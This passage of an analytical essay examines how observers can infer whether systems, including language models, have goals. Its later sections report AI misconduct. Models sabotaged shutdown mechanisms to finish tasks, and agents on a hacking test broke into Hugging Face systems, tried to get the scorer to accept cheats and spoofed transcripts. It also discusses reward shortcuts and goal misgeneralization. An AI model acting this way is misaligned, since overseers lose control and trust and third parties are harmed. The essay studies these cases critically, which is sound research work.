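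This shows that some autonomous systems raise undecidable questions, but not that all do. Suppose a toy mouse runs round a loop of ten floor tiles, each of which is black or white. A switch inside the toy has two positions. At each step, the toy's next move depends on the switch and the colour of the tile beneath it, and the toy can flip either one. The toy meets all three conditions, but it has only 2 × 10 × 2¹⁰ = 20,480 possible situations, so it must have started repeating after that many steps. An observer who runs a copy for 20,480 steps can therefore find out whether the toy will ever reach any given situation.

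Azadi's first theorem excludes toys like this one, because it covers only agents that can achieve arbitrary goals. But those goals include running any program, so the theorem assumes most of what it is meant to prove. Real mice can't achieve arbitrary goals either. Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited resources, which no real system has.

Even if some questions about every agent's behaviour are undecidable, an observer who finds such a question about a system can't conclude that the system is an agent. Rule 110, for example, is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. With a long enough row it can run any program, so some questions about its behaviour are also undecidable, yet it doesn't seem to be trying to achieve anything.

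Undecidability also has little to do with predicting the next action. Anyone who has the agent's program and knows its current situation can find out what it will do next by running the program for one step. The undecidable question is whether something will ever happen, with no time limit.

Azadi tries to connect the two through computational irreducibility, which means that no way of finding out what a system will do is much quicker than running it. But a system can be undecidable and still allow shortcuts. Suppose a universal machine pauses after each step and doubles the length of the pause every time. Whether it will ever halt is still undecidable, but after a million clock ticks it will have taken only about 20 steps, so an observer who skips the pauses can work out its state very quickly.

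Azadi also holds that AI systems can't have genuine agency, because they can only follow algorithms. The theorem doesn't support this claim, since the agent in its proof follows an algorithm too.

### Surprise inside the system

Events can also surprise the system itself, as when a mouse runs to a dish where it expects cheese and finds the dish empty. In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) use the term "internal gap" for the difference between what a system anticipates and what happens to it. They argue that living things use this gap to correct themselves. They also describe an external gap, between how a system works and an observer's model of it.

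One of their examples is the bacterium *E. coli*, which turns down its respiration genes when the temperature rises, because in its normal surroundings warmth signals that oxygen is about to run out. When experimenters reversed this association, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. An observer who modelled the response as a fixed rule would have made wrong predictions from then on.

The internal gap doesn't make a system unpredictable to anyone else. An experimenter who has just emptied the dish can predict where the mouse will go and that it will be surprised. Horibe and Suzuki warn against treating the external gap as mere prediction error. In their view, a bacterium would still be an agent if an observer had a perfect model of it, because the bacterium generates the constraints on its own behaviour. But elsewhere they characterise agency by a difference between the system's dynamics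 and the observer's model, which a perfect model would remove. Their first account is easier to defend, but it makes agency depend on where a system's organisation comes from rather than on whether the system is unpredictable.

This is also why they deny that deep learning systems are agents. Such systems may have rich internal states that guide their behaviour, but their designers chose the objective. Bacteria count as minimal agents and humans as the fullest kind. One difficulty with this view is that an engineer's exact copy of a bacterium might not count as an agent, even if it behaved just like the original in every experiment.

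In *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami give unpredictability a much larger role. Their example is Sid, who climbs a hill because he wants to. If a process in Sid's brain is enough to explain the climb, his wanting to climb seems to play no part in causing it. They conclude that if goals do affect behaviour, their effect must be measurable in principle but not fully predictable from the body's physiology alone. They expect the effect to appear as extra random fluctuations, which they call irruptions. On their account, the body amplifies these fluctuations, and its organisation turns them into behaviour that suits the goal.

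This implies that physiological activity becomes less predictable when behaviour has a goal, which researchers can test. Froese and colleagues describe the application to thermodynamics as speculative, and they accept that the many processes contributing to an organism's entropy production are hard to separate. Even a clear rise in unpredictability could have an ordinary, unmeasured cause. Fluctuations alone also can't explain why a mouse goes to the cheese instead of the water. In the theory, the body's organisation explains that choice, and it might work equally well with ordinary noise.

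The argument about Sid is also open to question. A helium balloon rises because helium is less dense than air. Someone with enough computing power could predict the ascent from the movements of all the molecules, without mentioning density, but density would still explain why the balloon rises. Sid's wish could explain his climb in the same way, even if nothing in his brain were random.

### Unpredictable routes to a predictable end

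*Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness* (Biehl and Polani, 2015) makes unpredictability only half of its test for agency. An observer sees an apparent action when the same observation leads to different results at different times and nothing in the observer's memory accounts for the difference. Biehl and Polani measure this by the entropy of the next observation, given the current one and the observer's memory. The other half is apparent goal-directedness, which they measure by how much a compression program such as gzip can shorten the record.

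A speck jittering in a liquid shows apparent actions but almost no pattern. A ball in flight has a pattern, but an observer who remembers where it was a moment ago sees no apparent actions. A thief trying to guess the combination of a safe shows both, because each guess is unpredictable but the thief never repeats one. If the safe has 1,000 combinations and the thief tries them all, an ideal compression program could shorten the record of guesses by about 14%. However, gzip works by finding repeated strings, so it wouldn't be able to use the lack of repeats to shorten the record.

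The mouse also passes the combined test. A record of 1,000 turns takes up 1,000 bits, and an ideal program could compress it to about 722. But a bent coin that lands heads 80% of the time gives the same figures, so the test still can't identify a goal. Any pattern is enough to pass, whereas a goal should produce a pattern of success.

A system has Vingean agency for an observer who can't predict its actions but can predict that they will succeed. The name refers to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict someone smarter than oneself. For example, most people who take their car to a good mechanic don't know which parts the mechanic will remove, but they expect the car to work afterwards.

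Suppose a large maze has twenty routes to the cheese, and the observer thinks the mouse is equally likely to take any of them. Their uncertainty about the route is log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. If the mouse reaches the cheese with probability 0.95, the uncertainty about whether it will arrive is only about 0.29 bits. An observer who knows the mouse wants the cheese can therefore predict where it will end up much better than which route it will take.

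An observer who knows less than the agent can also learn from what it does. Suppose the observer knows that the original mouse wants cheese but doesn't know which arm the cheese is in. If the two arms are equally likely and the mouse goes left, the probability that the cheese is on the left rises from 50% to 80%. The observer can treat the mouse's turn as evidence about the cheese without separately modelling the mouse's beliefs. This stops working when the observer knows something that the mouse doesn't. For example, an experimenter who has secretly moved the cheese has to keep track of where the mouse thinks it is.

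Vingean agency disappears if the observer learns enough to predict the system's actions. Someone who discovers that the mouse always follows the left-hand wall can predict its route exactly, and the 4.3 bits fall to zero. The mouse is still just as likely to reach the cheese. Vingean agency therefore depends on the observer as well as the system, and a system can lose it without losing its goal. Even an observer who understands how ants find food may prefer to predict only that they will find it, because working out their paths takes too much effort.

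Unpredictable movements and a predictable result aren't enough to show agency, because a gas can have both. Suppose 100 molecules start in the left half of a box and spread out until each is equally likely to be in either half. An observer then has 100 bits of uncertainty about which molecules are in which half. But the chance that each half contains between 35 and 65 molecules is 99.8%, so the observer has only 0.02 bits of uncertainty about whether the molecules are split roughly evenly. By these figures, the gas has more Vingean agency than the mouse.

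The gas spreads out because almost every arrangement of its molecules is roughly even. Molecules scattered at random would be roughly even 99.8% of the time, so the spreading gives no reason to think the gas has a goal. A cheese-seeking mouse might reach the cheese in the time available on 95% of runs, and a mouse wandering at random on only 5%. Each arrival would then favour a cheese-seeking mouse over a wandering one by 0.95/0.05 = 19 to 1. The observer needs this comparison because the entropy of the outcome is 0.29 bits whether the mouse succeeds or fails 95% of the time.

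Comparing the result with chance doesn't rule out every counterexample. A ball dropped into a bowl full of pegs bounces around unpredictably, but it always ends up at the bottom. A ball placed at a random point in the bowl would seldom be at the bottom, so the dropped ball gets there more often than it would by chance, even though it has no goal.

### Tightly constrained futures

One exploratory proposal is almost the opposite, that agents are the systems whose futures are most tightly constrained. An observer who knows little about a system's state or surroundings considers all the paths the system might follow, then looks for a simple way of assigning probabilities that divides these paths into a plausible set and an implausible one. For an agent, the plausible set is small, with a large drop in probability at its edge. Inanimate systems have barely any such set, and humans are somewhere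 in between.

The better the mouse is at pursuing its goal, the more tightly its possible histories are constrained. If it tosses a coin on each of ten runs, all the histories are equally likely. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, each mistake makes a history 4 times less likely, and the history without mistakes has a probability of 11%. At 99% accuracy, each mistake makes a history 99 times less likely, and the history without mistakes has a probability of 90%.

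This proposal is compatible with Vingean agency, although the two seem to conflict. If a mouse always takes the shortest route through a maze, it has only one possible path. An observer who can't work out which route is shortest may still think that twenty are possible. The mouse's goal then tightly constrains its behaviour, even though the observer can't predict which route it will take.

But the future of a clockwork mouse that always turns left is fully constrained, and so is the path of a stone dropped from a known height. Requiring the observer to know little about the surroundings might exclude these cases, since where the stone lands depends on where someone dropped it, but it wouldn't exclude the ball in the bowl, which reaches the bottom from any starting point. The proposal also depends on what counts as a simple way of assigning probabilities, which it doesn't define.

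### Blocked routes and changed consequences

An experimenter can learn more by interfering with the system. If they block one of the twenty routes, a mouse that wants the cheese should find another. Suppose the mouse reaches the cheese on three runs, each with a different route blocked. If a cheese-seeker would still succeed 95% of the time and a wanderer 5%, the odds in favour of the cheese-seeker are 19³ = 6,859 to 1.

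Finding a way round an obstacle isn't enough to show a goal, though. Water running downhill goes round a stone, and a gas spreads through a second hole if someone blocks the first. But water collects in a hollow even if there is lower ground just beyond the edge, because it can't climb out, whereas a mouse can walk away from the cheese to get round a wall. The test is therefore more informative if the experimenter blocks every route that leads steadily closer to the goal. A toy that turns right whenever it meets a wall might still pass in some mazes, so the experimenter should also move the walls between runs.

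Another test is to change the effects of the system's actions. In an essay for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If someone replaced the lawn with grass that needed no water, he would probably stop. A gas would still spread evenly through its box if doing so set off an explosion. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues (2022) define agents in roughly this way, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

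MacDermott and colleagues represent this in a causal diagram. One arrow runs from the sprinkler to the colour of the grass. The diagram also treats Mr Jones's watering policy and the way the grass responds to water as variables that an experimenter could change. If changing how the grass responds also changes the policy, an arrow runs from the response to the policy. With suitable experiments, an algorithm can detect such arrows and use them to suggest which variables are decisions and which are goals. For ideal game-theoretic players, refined versions of these conditions identify decisions and goals exactly.

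The system must have a chance to adapt. If the grass unexpectedly turns brown this week, Mr Jones can't adjust this week's watering, because he has already decided how much to water. Even after a lasting change, a system may take time to respond, as the rats did when the rewards changed. MacDermott and colleagues note that a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve thicker fur over many generations.

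The answer can therefore depend on how long the observer waits and on what they include in the system. Suppose someone connects a thermostat to a cooler instead of a heater. The thermostat will keep switching the cooler on when the room is too cold, so by itself it doesn't adapt. But its manufacturer would soon change the wiring, so the thermostat and the manufacturer together do adapt.

Mr Jones doesn't have to be unpredictable to pass this test. MacDermott and colleagues require only that he has more than one option, and allow that an observer may be able to predict his choice. A neighbour who knows his habits might be able to predict exactly when he will turn the sprinkler on, and that he would leave it off if the grass no longer needed water.

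## What behaviour reveals about the goals of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the network gives every possible next token a probability, and the program that runs the network picks one. A setting called the sampling temperature, T, controls how random the pick is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0 it picks the most likely token.

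Suppose the network gives "cheese" a probability of 0.8 and "water" a probability of 0.2.

| Temperature | Chance of "cheese" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 94% | 0.32 bits |
| 1 | 80% | 0.72 bits |
| 2 | 67% | 0.92 bits |

The network's weights, the numbers adjusted by training, are the same in every row. Any goals the network has must therefore be the same too, so this unpredictability is not evidence about them. Temperature has the same effect as 1/β. An observer who treated the model as a soft-optimal mouse would estimate β at 1.39 in the second row and 0.35 in the last, but these estimates would only measure the temperature, which somebody else set.

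Temperature can affect what a model achieves. If a higher setting adds a 1% chance of a serious slip at each step, the chance of getting through 100 steps without one is 37%. Researchers who compare how well two models pursue a goal therefore need to know the temperature of each.

An observer who ignores the randomness can always describe a language model's text as maximising a reward, namely the log-probability the model assigns to that text. This is true even of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so an observer can't learn a model's goals by scoring it against its own text.

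The observer has to look for goals in the text's effects on the world, such as whether a program passes its tests or what a user does next. The same words can have an effect in one situation but not in another, so a hypothesis about such a goal can turn out to be wrong.

### Recovering the reward from a tuned model

After a chat model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and developers then adjust the language model so that its replies score highly on that network. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat this as a form of inverse reinforcement learning because it builds a reward function from human data. Other researchers have tried to recover the reward function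 from the finished model.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested whether a model's reward could be recovered from its outputs. They trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using a reward for non-toxic text, so they knew what the method should recover. They then paired non-toxic outputs from after this training with toxic outputs from before it, and looked for a reward function that scored the non-toxic ones higher. The recovered functions distinguished toxic from non-toxic test sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

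They also trained new models with the recovered reward functions. The smaller model's rate of toxic outputs fell from 12.4% to 6.2% with the recovered reward, compared with 6.7% with the original. For the larger model, the original reward barely lowered the rate, from 23.7% to 22.2%, and the recovered one did about as well.

The examples given to the method were sorted by toxicity, so a program that had only learned to recognise toxic sentences would also have scored well. The accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the method could find a goal nobody had thought of. The method also produced more than one answer. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the smaller model's reward function during the search, and compared eight that classified sentences about equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded its absence. Joselowitz and colleagues count this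 variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but it is less helpful to an auditor who wants to know what the model's developers rewarded.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare replies from a tuned model with replies from its predecessor to the same prompts. They assume that tuning maximised a reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. If λ is the strength of the penalty, then

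reward = λ log(tuned probability / earlier probability) + a constant for the prompt.

Suppose the earlier model gave each of two replies a probability of 0.5, and the tuned model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. With λ = 1/ln 2, the rewards are 0.68 and −1.32, each plus the constant, so they differ by 2, as they do for the mouse. If the earlier model had already favoured the first reply by 0.8 to 0.2, the difference would be zero, because the recovered reward covers only what tuning changed, not any preference the model already had.

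Computing the constant would require summing over every possible reply. Beigi and colleagues avoid this by training a network to pick out the tuned model's reply from a set in which the other replies come from the earlier model. They report a correlation of at least 0.89 between the recovered rewards and the true ones. Models they trained on the recovered rewards also won about half of their comparisons with the original tuned model, as near-copies would.

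A reward that fits well describes how the two models differ, which can help developers find out whether tuning taught the model a shortcut, such as writing longer answers instead of better ones. As with the log-probability reward, a good fit doesn't show that the tuned model has a goal. Beigi and colleagues split the recovered reward into features and flag those that contribute unusually much to replies already known to exploit a shortcut, so somebody has to have noticed the shortcut first.

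### Honesty and kindness about a bad cake

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing model of polite speech in people to infer how language models weigh a remark's different effects on a listener against each other. In one scenario, someone asks what an expert thought of their cake, and the prompt gives the expert's private rating, from one to five stars. The language model then chooses what the expert would say from four descriptions and their negations.

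The method assumes that the speaker picks each remark with probability proportional to exp(α × utility), which is the soft-optimal formula with α in place of β. The utility is a weighted sum of three parts:

- how well the listener could work out the true rating
- how good a rating the listener would infer
- how well the remark conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to show.

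A speaker who wants to be both honest and kind may call a one-star cake "not amazing". In an earlier study by Yoon and colleagues, people with both aims used more indirect remarks like this for bad ratings.

Murthy and colleagues inferred how much weight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI put on being informative and on being kind. Instructions to be informative or to be kind shifted these weights in the expected directions, and by more than the same instructions shifted people's. Models that reasoned before answering put more weight on being informative than on being kind. In eight training runs with open models, the weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the training method.

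The fitted weights predicted answers that Murthy and colleagues had held back, with a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights chosen at random. Random weights are easy to beat, and a plain table of how often the model makes each remark about each rating might predict the answers just as well without assuming that the model has values. The weights were fitted to remarks about cakes, and they would be better evidence of a goal if they also predicted what the model says in a different kind of conversation. Those predictions would have to account for the prompt, since a one-line instruction is enough to change the weights.

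### Can't or didn't try

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it makes little effort. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that capability can confound behavioural measures in this way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring the abilities first. Their score is

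(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it does the task badly.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10% of the height. One measurement of a 10 cm block is typically off by 1 cm, while the average of nine is typically off by about 0.33 cm. In a separate test, the model only estimates the height of a single block. Everitt and colleagues use its errors in that test to simulate the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully in the full task.

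With four blocks, a random pair has an average height of 15 cm and the best pair 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 16.8 cm, but its towers average 16.4 cm. Its score is then (16.4 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.78.

Everitt and colleagues ran eight models 30 times on each task for each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on some task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower anyway. Everitt and colleagues checked separately that the longer text in the larger task didn't cause the drop in measurements.

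The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and mostly on two further tests, including one of whether a model rebuilds a tower that has fallen. This suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property. Encouragement such as "really go for it" improved the results of one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

A low score doesn't show that a model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly, and measuring carefully conflicts with both. The score also depends on the assumption that a small task takes less motivation than a large one. If a model was careless in the height test too, its measured ability would be too low and its score too high. The study dates from spring 2025, and the researchers left out reasoning models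 because those models kept inventing the results of their own actions, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Another way to look for a goal is to run the same task many times and see whether the failures resemble each other. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

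Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. The idea is that a model with a wrong goal should fail the same way each time, while an incoherent model, or "hot mess", should fail differently each time.

Suppose a trainer wants a mouse to fetch cheese, and scores each run 1 if the mouse succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the mouse succeeds with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p).

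| Mouse | Success rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cheese | 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Wants water | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |

The mouse that wants cheese has the most incoherent errors, although it has a goal and the coin-tosser doesn't. Error-incoherence measures how inconsistently a system fails, and a system that has the right goal but sometimes slips will fail inconsistently. With one task and two outcomes, error-incoherence equals the success rate.

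Temperature also affects error-incoherence. Suppose a model answers a two-option question immediately and gets it right 40% of the time at T = 1. Its error-incoherence is 40%. At T = 0, the model has the same weights but always gives the wrong answer, so its error-incoherence is zero.

Hägele and colleagues usually took at least 30 samples per question from each model, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks covered science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

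Models with the same success rate can differ in error-incoherence. A model that always gets one question right and another wrong has an average accuracy of 50% and an error-incoherence of zero. A model that gets each question right half the time has the same accuracy but an error-incoherence of 50%.

As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend is noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a surface. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, so their ability to head for the right point improved faster than their consistency in reaching it. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected in theory, but this isn't possible for actions that an agent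 can't undo.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are unlikely to come from pursuing a stable goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that their paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word, and that its experiments couldn't support conclusions about future systems, whatever the results. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models being tested.

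The table of mice supports the complaint about definitions. An agent with a fixed goal can also vary its behaviour on purpose, as a thief does when trying a new combination each time. For the open-ended safety questions, which have no correct answer, Hägele and colleagues measured only how much the wording of the answers varied. Variation in wording is even weaker evidence about goals. The experiments are still evidence against the possibility that these models' mistakes on these tasks mostly come from steadily pursuing the same wrong result. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, and they expect bias to dominate where developers have rewarded the wrong thing.

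### Giving a model what it seems to want

People usually stop working toward something once they have it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of intention on this. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were it guaranteed to bring about that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get it anyway, but he doesn't intend to destroy the car, since he would start the fire even if the car were going to burn regardless.

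An outside observer can apply a behavioural version of the definition by guaranteeing the outcome and watching whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with the original if the agent makes the best choice however the observer changes the situation, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

In one trial of the test, a user who seemed to be having a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin. The model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help, because its advice changed once help was assured. In another trial, GPT-4 was told to get the user to say "banana". It gave hints about a long yellow fruit and stopped when the user said the word, but kept hinting when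 the user said "apple" instead.

The test went wrong when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

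An experimenter can move a mouse's cheese without giving the mouse any other information. With a language model, the change is usually a sentence, which can affect the model's behaviour in ways besides guaranteeing an outcome. If the sentence says that the user already knows how to make a particular explosive, one control would be to name the same explosive but say that the user doesn't know how to make it. If the model still refused, the name would be responsible.

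The experimenter also needs many samples. If a model recommended aspirin half the time whether or not an ambulance was coming, there would be a 25% chance that a single pair of replies showed the pattern Ward and colleagues saw. They present their cases as demonstrations, and the cases are more useful as examples of how to run the test than as evidence of what GPT-4 intended.

### Goals that separate only after training

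In the video game CoinRun, a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin, which is normally at the right-hand end of the level. In 2022, di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin. As Ward and colleagues recount, the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level. It could still avoid obstacles, but it was pursuing a different goal from the one its trainers intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

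In every normal level, an agent would take the same actions whether its goal was to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end, so no training record, however long, can distinguish the two goals. The same is true of a mouse whose cheese has always been on the left. But suppose the cheese is on the right in just ten runs, and the mouse goes toward it in eight of them. Assume the odds for "wants cheese" over "wants to go left" start even, and that each run toward the cheese multiplies them by 4 and each run away divides them by 4. After the ten runs, the odds are 4⁸⁻² = 4,096 to 1.

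Those ten runs would also help the trainer, because "go left" would no longer earn the full reward. Agents trained on levels with the coin in many places learned to collect it wherever it was. The intention test also separates the two kinds of agent. When the experimenters put a coin in front of the agent without the varied training, so that it was bound to get it, the agent still ran on to the end, but the agent with the varied training no longer headed there.

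Language models can instead learn shortcuts because the reward itself favours them. Beigi and colleagues list examples from recent work, such as long answers, agreement with a user who is wrong, and code that passes the tests without doing the job. If the human judgements used to train a reward model favour long answers, the reward model may score length itself, and a language model that pads its answers is then doing what its training rewarded. In CoinRun the reward was right, but the coin was always at the end of the level during training.

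Hägele and colleagues divide bias in the same way, into how far the model departs from the training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. Developers need to know which kind they have, because more varied examples would have fixed the failure in CoinRun but won't fix a reward that is wrong everywhere. An outsider can't tell which it is from behaviour in training, and may not be able to see the reward at all.

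The possible goals of recent models are harder to tell apart than reaching a coin and reaching a wall. A model rewarded in training for finishing tasks may have learned to do what users want, to finish tasks, or to get high scores. These goals usually lead to the same actions, but two recent disputes are about cases in which they would lead to different ones.

### Why some models resisted shutdown

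Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, tested whether models would let somebody switch them off partway through a task. The worry, as *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* explains, is that models learn during training to get around obstacles, and a shutdown is an obstacle to finishing a task. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that in more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task.

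Models that resist being shut down may want to keep running, or they may take their task to be more important than an instruction about shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested the second explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's written reasoning suggested a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main job. The researchers then changed the prompt to say explicitly that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, and the resistance disappeared.

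This is strong evidence that the model doesn't put survival above its instructions. If a model that did so still resisted on 30% of runs under the new prompt, the chance of seeing no resistance in 20 runs would be 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. But the experiment can't rule out a weaker preference for staying on. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argued that the model may recognise that staying on is useful for many goals, but not consider this important enough to override an explicit instruction. The table adds a third experiment, which would help to distinguish such a preference from a misunderstanding.

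| What the model might want | Original prompt | Shutdown explicitly comes first | No task left and no instruction about shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| To finish the task, which it takes to be the priority | resists | complies | complies |
| To keep running, whatever its instructions | resists | resists | resists |
| To keep running, unless clearly told otherwise | resists | complies | resists |

The last column applies the test that Ward and colleagues use, since a model that has finished its task no longer needs to stay on to complete it. A model that expected more tasks might still resist being turned off in order to do them.

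Palisade found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. This is some evidence against the ambiguity explanation. If models resisted only because it was unclear which instruction took priority, putting the shutdown instruction in the system prompt should have reduced resistance. Perhaps the models gave more weight to whatever came with the task. Resistance can depend on where an instruction appears as well as what it says, so the resistance rate from a single prompt is a poor measure of the strength of any goal the model has.

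The two explanations may also overlap. A commenter on *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* suggested that resisting shutdown to finish the current task is a short-sighted form of self-preservation, and that there will be a gradient between the two. An agent that protects itself for the next five minutes of work differs from one that protects itself for the next year mainly in the time horizon of its goals. Experimenters could look for this gradient by varying how much work remains.

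### Motives in the Hugging Face logs

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Unlike the researchers in the shutdown dispute, they had to infer a motive after the event, mainly from the agents' actions, messages and written reasoning.

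The investigators concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked, not to steal the test's answers, which would have been the obvious motive, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the report, describes days of effort to get the scorer to accept cheats. Knowing how the scorer works helps with that, so learning about it may have been a means of cheating more than a goal in itself. A reader of an investigator's essay from the blog Planned Obsolescence proposed a simpler motive, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task. This is compatible with the investigators' account, since an agent that wants a high score has a reason to study the scorer.

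It is hard to tell from the logs whether the agents wanted a high score or wanted to do the task, because they would have written much the same things about the scorer in either case. It could help to rerun the task with agents that know they will get full marks whatever they do. Those that want only the score should then lose interest in the scorer, while those that want to solve the problems should keep working on them.

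The investigators were more confident about the overall pattern than about individual agents. One of them thought they understood the agents' reasoning fairly well in general on some important points, such as whether the agents knew their behaviour was unwanted, but stressed how difficult such investigations are. A single motive can't describe every agent. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and the rest may have had different priorities or may never have become involved. One agent called another's actions malicious and decided to stay out, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

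According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed, a problem that the mouse's record didn't have. The investigators could count only the spoofs they found. Reading more transcripts would make up for random errors, but an agent that falsifies its own record can choose what to hide. The errors then depend on the behaviour, like those from glare in one arm of the maze, and more transcripts of the same kind won't remove the bias.

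They also depended on OpenAI for access. Their report states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where noted. A commenter on the report still criticised OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

METR has since called for deeper inquiries into such incidents, as The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs that rewarded it. They would also try to determine whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances, which a log of their actions can't show. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

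## Looking for goals inside a trained network

A log records only what a system did and wrote. Researchers with access to the network can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes in turning input into output. The network computes them in stages called layers, each using the results of the one before.

Suppose one toy mouse contains a list of the correct turns for a thousand mazes, and another works out a route to the cheese. They behave identically in those mazes, but someone who opens them up can tell them apart and predict that only the second will reliably find the cheese in a new maze.

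Looking inside a mouse's brain won't settle whether it wants cheese, or wants water and plans backwards, choosing the option it likes less. If its brain computes +1 for the cheese arm of a maze and −1 for the water arm, and it usually turns toward the arm with the higher number, those numbers could measure how much it wants each option or how much it dislikes it.

### Reading an activation and changing it

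A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. A linear probe, the simplest kind, scores each possible answer by a weighted sum of the activations and picks the answer with the highest score.

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Suppose the toymaker gives the clockwork mouse a nose that registers which arm the cheese is in, but doesn't connect it to the wheels. A probe on the nose will locate the cheese every time, but the mouse will still go left 80% of the time wherever the cheese is. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers can change the activation and watch the behaviour. If they make the nose register cheese on the right when it is on the left, the clockwork mouse's behaviour won't change, but a real mouse that relies on its nose will go left only 20% of the time.

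Both steps need a comparison. A powerful probe might compute the answer itself, so researchers also train one on the raw input to see how well it does without the network's activations. A large enough change to the activations will disrupt almost any network, so they also try random changes of the same size.

### A network with two goals

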